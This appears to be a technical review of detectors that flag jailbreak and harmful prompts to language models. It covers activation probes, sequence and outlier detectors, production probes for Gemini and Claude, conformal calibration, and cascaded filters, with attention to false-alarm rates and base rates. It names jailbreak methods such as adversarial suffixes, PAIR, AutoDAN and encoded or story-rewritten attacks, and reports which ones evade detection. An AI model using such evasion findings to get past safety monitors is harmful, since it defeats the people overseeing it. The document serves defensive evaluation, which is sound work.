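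The probes differ in design as well as training data, and SafeSwitch's data may contain requests similar to those in AdvBench. Even so, the last token's activations must contain the information needed to recognize these prompts. The false-alarm rate on harmless XSTest prompts was 23% to 36%, lower than before but still high.

A good probe might just recognize harmful vocabulary more reliably. Tsatsos tested this by training probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words appear in both classes. Each test held out one kind of harmless prompt and its harmful counterparts from training, so the probe couldn't memorize their particular words. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. The activations evidently contain information about harm that the simple text classifiers could not learn from the same examples.

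On another benchmark, OR-Bench, this advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark counts as safe. Tsatsos infers that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Automatic moderation can make mistakes, so some of those prompts may be mislabelled, but probably not as many as a third.

The probes in that study came from base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to refuse requests. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to later models that the same or other developers had trained from those base models. In the later models, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. An operator may therefore be able to keep a probe when updating a model, but would still need to check its threshold.

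Narrow training data explains much of the collapse in *False Sense of Security*, but broader data hasn't removed the false alarms. A separate safety model that reasons about each prompt before it decides can do better on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% for one such model. Running it takes much more computation than multiplying activations by a set of weights.

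### Harmful requests inside jailbreaks

So far, the harmful prompts were mostly plain requests. Doda put harmful requests into published jailbreak templates to see whether the same probes would still recognize them. The table compares the last-token probe with a second detector that uses the whole sequence of tokens:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, plain requests, last-token probe | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
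| Recall, same requests in jailbreaks, last-token probe | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Recall, same jailbreaks, sequence detector | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| False alarms on XSTest, last-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| False alarms on XSTest, sequence detector | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more jailbreaks but cause still more false alarms. The evidence it missed was often earlier in the prompt. Doda located the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks and applied the same probe to its tokens. The probe detected all 279, even though its score had dropped below the threshold by the last token.

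Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token flagged all the jailbreaks, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. A word such as "kill" can produce a high score before the rest of the sentence shows that it means stopping a computer process.

The sequence detector instead fits one statistical model to the activations of harmful training prompts and another to those of harmless ones. Each model describes how activations typically change from token to token. For a new prompt of T tokens, the score is

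score = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T

Unfamiliar text lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect can cancel out, which doesn't happen in an outlier score.

The low false alarm rates on XSTest are promising, but the detector could be succeeding partly by recognizing jailbreak templates. These templates add a story, a role or other instructions around the request, while XSTest prompts are short questions. A test of this would need harmless requests in the same templates, such as a role-play that asks for a recipe. Doda presents the detector as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished defence, and leaves jailbreaks of controlled length to future work.

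### Training probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind researchers have tried to avoid these errors by training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their probes for detecting requests to carry out cyberattacks. The training set had only 3,175 examples. It included attacks, ordinary chatbot and coding prompts, and harmless security questions that look like attacks, which they call hard negatives. One such question is a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened.

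The researchers tested the probes on kinds of prompts that differed from the training data. Some of the test prompts hid a short request in computer code, with a total length of up to about a million tokens. They compared several ways of combining the scores of individual tokens:

| Test prompts | Average of all tokens | Highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
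| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Recall** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 86.3% | 88.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 0.9% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Known jailbreak methods | 29.5% | 97.1% | 97.6% | 91.3% |
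| Attacks rewritten as stories | 52.4% | 85.9% | 57.5% | 79.4% |

A probe that averages scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because averaging dilutes the attack, as it does with perplexity. Using the highest running average instead catches these attacks but flags 13.6% of long harmless prompts. One probe that kept the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of them. Even a filter trained on labelled data has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer document.

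The selected probe is a small network that computes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It has a low false-alarm rate on both short and long code, where perplexity filters are weak. It also detected nearly all the known jailbreak methods, although none were in its training data. But it missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories, so fluent attacks remain hard to detect even with a carefully trained probe.

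The 6.7% false alarm rate on harmless security questions is uncertain. The published percentages fit a test set of 149 questions, which would mean ten false alarms and a true rate between about 3% and 12%. The rate also reflects the researchers' choice to weight a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a security question. A security professional might therefore see far more false alarms than the average user.

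### Training probes for Claude

Anthropic uses probes to look for attempts to get help from its chatbot Claude with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from all layers of the model. The probe monitors the model's answer as well as the prompt, so it uses information that is unavailable to a filter on incoming prompts.

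A language model wrote the training conversations, following written rules about what is allowed. Each label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences. If training treated every token in such a conversation as harmful, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings.

The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position t a weight in the loss:

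weight of position t = exp(zₜ) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

Here z is the averaged score. If a conversation has one position with a score of −3 and another with a score of 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for giving the opening of a harmful conversation a low score, but any confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a high weight and a large penalty. The averaging also keeps a single token with an unusually high score from causing an alarm.

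The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had asked to attack its systems. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a separate language model trained for the same task, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

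In the full system, when the probe raises an alarm, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines both results. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to this second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in every 110 exchanges the probe had flagged.

Both figures include any real attacks in the traffic, so neither is a false-alarm rate. The 5.5% also comes from a threshold chosen for a first check, and would probably be much lower if the probe were the only check. For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's earlier system, which did not use a probe, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

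These probes have a much narrower task than a general jailbreak filter. It is easier to write training examples for weapons or cyberattacks than for every request a model should refuse. The results show that probes can be accurate enough for practical use on such a task, but not how these probes would handle requests they weren't trained to detect, such as a request for a fraudulent letter or stalking advice.

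### A detector that flags prompts between two groups

Derya and Sunar's Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) is a hybrid method that uses labels to choose what to measure and then flags outliers. It relies on the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that earlier research linked to whether the model refuses a request. RTV estimates this direction at each layer from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

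For a new prompt, RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activations and that direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. RTV computes it at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. In the paper's convention, harmless prompts mostly have positive values and harmful ones negative values.

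RTV then computes the Mahalanobis distance from the 15 numbers to a cluster of 100 harmless prompts and to a cluster of 100 harmful ones. Its score is the smaller of the two:

score = min(distance to harmless cluster, distance to harmful cluster)

RTV flags prompts that are far from both the harmless and harmful clusters, meaning that the model processes them neither like ordinary requests nor like those it normally refuses. A plain harmful request is close to the harmful cluster and passes, on the assumption that the model will refuse it anyway. The operator doesn't need any jailbreak examples.

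Using 15 features instead of thousands makes the distance much easier to estimate. With 20 or more prompts in each cluster, the threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% was between 4.5 and 5.2, compared with a theoretical value of 5.0 for a single cluster with 15 Gaussian features. With ten prompts per cluster, the threshold rose to 11.0 and the detector missed more attacks.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on Llama-3-8B with 50 prompts from each of nine kinds of attack:

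| Attack | Recall |
|---|---|
| Zulu, Base64, SAA, DrAttack and Puzzler | 100% each |
| IJP | 96% |
| GCG (adversarial suffixes) | 88% |
| AutoDAN (readable attacks) | 72% |
| PAIR (natural-sounding attacks from a language model) | 58% |

It also caught all 164 prompts from a newer suffix attack that had inspired its design, but only 81% of them at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. Its 58% detection rate on PAIR is much higher than perplexity filters usually achieve on fluent attacks, but PAIR was still the hardest attack in the test. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts.

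The false-alarm rate on harmless test prompts was 7% with the full reference set and 4% to 7% with smaller sets that had at least 20 prompts per cluster. The test used only 100 harmless prompts, so the true rate with the full set could be about 3% to 14%. The test prompts and the harmless prompts that define the cluster all came from Alpaca, so the rate is likely to be higher on prompts that are less like Alpaca's.

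Suppose that each of the 15 similarities averages 0.2 for harmless prompts and −0.2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation between them. A prompt whose similarities are all zero is two standard deviations from both averages on each one, which gives a total distance of 2 × √15, or about 7.7, from both clusters. At a threshold of 4.7, RTV would flag it. Correlations between the similarities, which are likely in practice, would usually make the distance smaller.

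This calculation does not depend on whether the prompt is an attack. A harmless question in a language the model handles poorly could fall between the clusters because the model has little basis for classifying it as either kind of request. A harmless security question could also fall there because it resembles both groups. A probe would have to place such a prompt on one side of its boundary and might pass it, whereas RTV treats distance from both groups as grounds for an alarm.

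RTV's perfect recall for attacks in Zulu and Base64 may mean that it detected the jailbreaks, or only that it flags anything in those forms. Testing it on harmless questions in the same forms would show which explanation is right, but Derya and Sunar's harmless test prompts were all Alpaca instructions.

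## Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

RTV flagged 7 of 100 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 7%. Most services receive far more harmless prompts than attacks, so even a rate this low can produce many more false alarms than correct ones. The operator has to set the threshold with this imbalance in mind and decide what to do with a flagged prompt.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 prompts are attacks, though the true share differs from service to service. The filter catches 99 of the attacks and flags 6.3% of the harmless prompts, the average rate for whole-prompt perplexity in the 2023 test on five chat models.

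| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 62,994 |
| Passed | 1 | 936,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Precision is 99 / 63,093, or about 0.16%, so one flag in 637 is correct. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged prompt would need about 2,100 hours.

The same calculation in odds shows how much evidence a flag provides:

odds that a flagged prompt is an attack = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (attacks / harmless prompts)

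The first factor is 0.99 / 0.063, or about 16, so a flag raises the odds of an attack only from 1:9,999 to about 1:636.

For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the filter could raise only 99 false alarms, a rate of about 1 in 10,000. That is more than 600 times lower than 6.3%. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, an operator would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms.

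The 99% recall is also optimistic, because it holds only if nearly all attacks have unusual text. If 50 of the 100 attacks are fluent and the filter misses all of them, it catches about 50. The number of false alarms stays the same, so precision drops to about 0.08%. For half of all alarms to be real attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000, and the filter would still miss half the attacks.

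Test sets with many attacks hide this problem. *CT0* (2026) reports a precision of 98.4% for a jailbreak detector with a false-alarm rate of 14.8%. The published figures imply that about nine in ten test prompts were attacks. In the assumed traffic, the same detector's precision would be about 0.06%.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates the precision of a detector for prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. Precision falls from 89% when one input in ten is an attack to 43% when one in 100 is, and to 7% when one in 1,000 is. The odds formula gives about 0.75% for one in 10,000.

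Precision also depends on which harmless inputs the service receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. When 2% of the inputs were attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7% if the harmless inputs were ordinary tasks and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

*PromptShield* (2025) expresses doubt that any provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks even 3% of harmless use. In the assumed traffic, 3% would be about 30,000 harmless prompts.

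### The maximum over harmful requests

In the 2023 test, the threshold was the highest score in a collection of plain harmful requests. If a new request comes from the same source as the n collected ones, each of the n + 1 requests is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new request has at most a 1 / (n + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold. For the 520 requests in AdvBench, that is about 0.2%.

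This rule ensures that plain harmful requests rarely trigger the filter, which is of little use to an operator. It gives no such guarantee for harmless prompts, which triggered the whole-prompt filter more than 30 times as often as plain harmful requests did. Adding requests to the collection can raise the threshold but never lower it, so a larger collection tends to make the filter more lenient.

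The guarantee no longer holds if the harmful requests change. For example, if they become longer or include more formulas, more of them will exceed the old maximum. Changes in the harmless traffic don't affect the guarantee, because it never covered that traffic.

### A quantile of harmless traffic

An operator can instead collect harmless prompts and set the threshold so that a chosen share α of them exceeds it:

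threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores

With 200 prompts and α = 5%, about ten prompts score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate on similar traffic should be about 5%. Because the sample is so small, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 2.5% to 9%.

A change in traffic can have a much larger effect. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for several detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written. One of the detectors was MTK, the method from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that follows a prompt's path through the layers. Its target was 5% on every model:

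| Model | MTK's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.2% |

All four false-alarm rates are too high to be explained by the small sample alone, so much of the excess must come from the difference between curated and real prompts. A linear probe on Llama-2 had the same problem, with a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. In the assumed traffic, an increase from 5% to 27.2% would add more than 220,000 false alarms.

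The remedy is to set the threshold on real traffic and reset it as the traffic changes. When Tehabsim and colleagues did so, they controlled false alarms better, but the stricter thresholds missed many attacks of some types, even though the AUC for some of these types was high. They also found that changing a detector's reference set could improve recall for one type of attack and reduce it for others.

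An operator who collects real traffic can't be sure that it is all harmless. In the assumed mix, 100 attacks in a million prompts would barely affect a threshold set for 5% false alarms. But with a target of 1 in 10,000, only 100 of the million prompts would score above the threshold, and nearly all of them could be attacks. The filter would then miss many similar attacks.

### Conformal calibration

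Conformal calibration turns a ranking against known examples into a guarantee that holds for samples of any size. For a new prompt, the filter counts how many of n harmless calibration prompts have a score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one, p is 5 / 1,000, or 0.005. The filter flags the prompt if p is no greater than α.

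The chance of a false alarm is at most α if the new harmless prompt and the n calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 prompts is equally likely. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, so the operator doesn't have to assume a normal one.

Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate even when the score is useless, so it doesn't guarantee any level of recall. A filter that gave every prompt a random score would meet the same limit but catch attacks no more often than it flagged harmless prompts.

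Also, p is not the probability that a prompt is harmless. With α at 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 99%, about half the flagged prompts in the assumed traffic would be harmless, even though each has a p of 0.0001 or less. An α this small requires at least 9,999 calibration prompts, because with n calibration prompts p can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1).

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new prompts, so one group of users can have a much higher false-alarm rate than another. The guarantee also fails when the traffic changes, because new prompts are no longer exchangeable with the calibration prompts. With 200 calibration prompts, the conformal threshold is almost the same as the ordinary quantile, so it would not have prevented MTK's false alarms on ToxicChat.

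### Conformal detection of new attack sources

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use conformal calibration for a different purpose, to monitor a stream of attack prompts and detect when they come from an unfamiliar source. A source is a particular attack method used against a particular model.

The monitor, Persist-3, first reduces the activations to at most 32 features. For each known source, it computes a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from that source and converts the distance into a conformal p. It then averages −log p over the last ten prompts and keeps the lowest average of any source:

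evidence = minimum over known sources of the average of −log p

The evidence is high only if no single known source explains the recent prompts well. Persist-3 raises an alarm if the evidence stays above the threshold for three prompts in a row.

An alarm therefore means that the attacks in a stream don't match any one known source. A false alarm occurs when the monitor reports a stream of familiar attacks as new. No stream contained prompts from harmless users, so these rates can't be compared with the 6.3%.

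The researchers tested 11 attack methods on four models, leaving out one method at a time as the new source. Long streams had 1,000 prompts, and short ones had 40 from each source. The researchers also repeated the short test after splitting the same data differently.

| Change in the stream | Alarms, long streams | Alarms, short streams | Alarms, short streams, second division |
|---|---|---|---|
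| None | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 | 10 of 2,425 (0.4%) |
| From one known source to another | 0.6% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| From a known source to a new one | 45.8% | 46.7% | 41.4% |

The first two rows show false alarms and the last shows recall. Switches between known sources caused more false alarms in the short streams at least partly because the threshold there was lower. In the first short test, all 507 first alarms after such a switch came within 11 prompts of it. That soon after a switch, the monitor's recent prompts still come from both sources, so as a group they match neither, even if each prompt is familiar.

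False alarms become more common when a stream switches often between known sources. In a stress test, Persist-3 raised a false alarm on 2.7% of streams that switched every 40 prompts and on 61% of streams that switched every five.

The conformal guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, but a monitor can raise a false alarm on every new prompt. Qian and colleagues also tested SR-DKW, a monitor that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. In the main test, it detected 64.8% of new sources, with no false alarms on unchanged streams. But in a follow-up with a threshold chosen on shorter streams, it raised a false alarm on 14.8% of unchanged streams of 1,000 prompts, compared with 1.0% for Persist-3.

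### TERM's alarms on harmless prompts

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens while it writes an answer. The score is an entropy, scaled so that 0 means attention to a single token and 1 means equal attention to all. TERM compares recent scores with those at the end of the prompt and adds up the differences.

To compare this signal with others, the researchers ran the monitors without changing the models' answers. They used 650 jailbreak prompts and 550 harmless ones on each of three models. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and a similar collection, OKTest.

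An alarm here means the score reached the threshold at any of the first 32 steps of the answer. The researchers divided the prompts into five parts. They set each threshold on four parts so that at most 5% of harmless answers caused an alarm, then tested it on the remaining part.

TERM's signal raised an alarm on 72 of the 1,650 harmless answers in the test parts (4.36%), compared with 84 (5.09%) for attention entropy alone. The second rate is slightly above the 5% limit because that limit applied only to the prompts used to set the threshold.

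The limit held fairly well for new prompts from the same two collections, but these results don't cover inputs such as Swedish questions or crash logs. Ordinary traffic could also cause fewer alarms than XSTest and OKTest, which contain prompts chosen to sound dangerous.

The same experiment shows that detectors with the same false-alarm limit can differ widely in recall. Two versions of TERM's signal each had a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms. The original version, which triggered alarms on high values, detected almost none of the jailbreaks. A version that used the data to determine whether high or low values should trigger an alarm detected 77.3% of them on average.

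Dang and colleagues separately report how often the full defence, which adjusts the model's activations, stops the model from properly answering harmless prompts. This over-refusal rate was 1.43% on Llama 3.1 8B. It can be lower than the alarm rate because the model can still answer a prompt that raises an alarm.

### Combining two filters

An operator with two filters can flag a prompt if either one objects or only if both do. Suppose each filter has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their decisions are independent, the combined rates follow by multiplication:

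rate for both = rate of A × rate of B

rate for either = rate of A + rate of B − rate for both

Flagging a prompt when either filter fires raises recall to 75% but nearly doubles the false-alarm rate, to 9.75%. Requiring both filters to fire cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.25% but lowers recall to 25%.

Two outlier filters are unlikely to be independent, because the same prompts look unusual to both. Suppose that 10% of harmless prompts are code and that each filter flags 41% of the code and 1% of everything else. Suppose also that half the attacks have a suffix and half are fluent, and that each filter catches 99% of the first kind and 1% of the second. Each filter then still has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the combinations behave differently, even if the filters are independent within each group:

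| Rule | Recall by simple multiplication | Actual recall | False alarms by simple multiplication | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter flags | 75% | 51% | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| Both filters flag | 25% | 49% | 0.25% | 1.7% |

Adding the second filter under the "either" rule catches almost no extra attacks, because both filters miss the fluent ones. Under the "both" rule, false alarms are almost seven times as common as the simple calculation predicts, and more than 99% of them affect people who send code. An operator should therefore run both filters on the same prompts and measure the combined rates directly.

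A second filter adds more if it detects something the first does not. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separately trained classifier provided complementary signals and worked better together than either did alone. Qian and colleagues added Persist-3 to MTK under the "either" rule, with every prompt after an alarm going to stricter review. In a replay of recorded attacks, this raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1%.

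Such a rule cannot lower recall, so some improvement was to be expected. Every 100 additional interventions would have stopped about seven attacks that had succeeded, assuming the review prevented a harmful answer. The replay contained no harmless traffic, so the number of false alarms the rule would add is unknown.

A filter can also reduce usefulness too much to justify the protection it adds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter that used a model with 7 billion parameters. It reduced attack success by 19.2% and usefulness by 8.9%, while a detector with 86 million parameters reduced attack success by 54.0% and usefulness by 0.8%.

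### Blocking or checking again

In the assumed traffic, blocking every flagged prompt would mean refusing 636 harmless prompts for each attack stopped. That makes sense only if stopping one attack is worth that many wrongful refusals. The model would also have refused some of the attacks without the filter.

The alternative is a cascade, in which a fast filter sends suspicious prompts to a slower check of their meaning. Suppose this check detects 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts. Of the 63,093 prompts flagged by the first filter, it would flag about 94 attacks and 630 harmless prompts. Precision would rise from 0.16% to 13%, and the overall false-alarm rate would fall to 0.063%.

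The 1% false-alarm rate has to hold for the prompts the first filter flags, which may be harder to judge than average ones. If the check wrongly flags 10% of them, about 6,300 false alarms remain and precision is 1.5%. In *CT0*, the fast detector sent about 34% of inputs to a slower check. The slower check increased both recall and false alarms, so a slower check isn't always more accurate on harmless prompts.

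A cascade also can't catch attacks that the first filter passes. If half the attacks are fluent and the first filter misses them, the slow check never receives them, and overall recall is at most 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the threshold of one first-stage classifier low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. They could accept more false alarms at this stage because a flag led to another check instead of a refusal.

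Kramár and colleagues describe a version with two thresholds. The probe decides alone if the score is very low or very high, and a language model judges the prompts in between. This saves computation but works only if missed attacks tend to have intermediate scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors and found that most of the attacks they missed had scores indicating near certainty that the input was harmless. A second check for uncertain cases would rarely have received these attacks.

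The cost of a cascade depends mainly on how many prompts reach the slow check:

average cost = cost of the fast filter + share sent on × cost of the slow check

In an early cascade from Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of that. The later system used much less compute because it replaced the first classifier with a probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed.

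Delay follows the same formula. In one test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), widening the range of scores that triggered a further check raised the average delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. The average understates the wait for people whose prompts often need the check.

Suppose the slow check takes one second and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless prompts it receives. With the invented filter that flags 41% of code and 1% of other text, two people who each send 20 harmless prompts a day would have very different experiences:

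| | Someone who sends code | Someone who sends other text |
|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged prompt | 8 refusals a day | 1 refusal every 5 days |
| Check every flagged prompt | 8 one-second waits a day, 1 refusal every 12 days | 1 one-second wait every 5 days, 1 refusal every 500 days |

The cascade adds an average delay of 50 milliseconds across all harmless prompts. It makes refusals rare for both people, though the one who sends code is still 41 times as likely to have a prompt refused. If the slow check also wrongly blocks 10% of the code it checks, that person gets about four refusals every five days.
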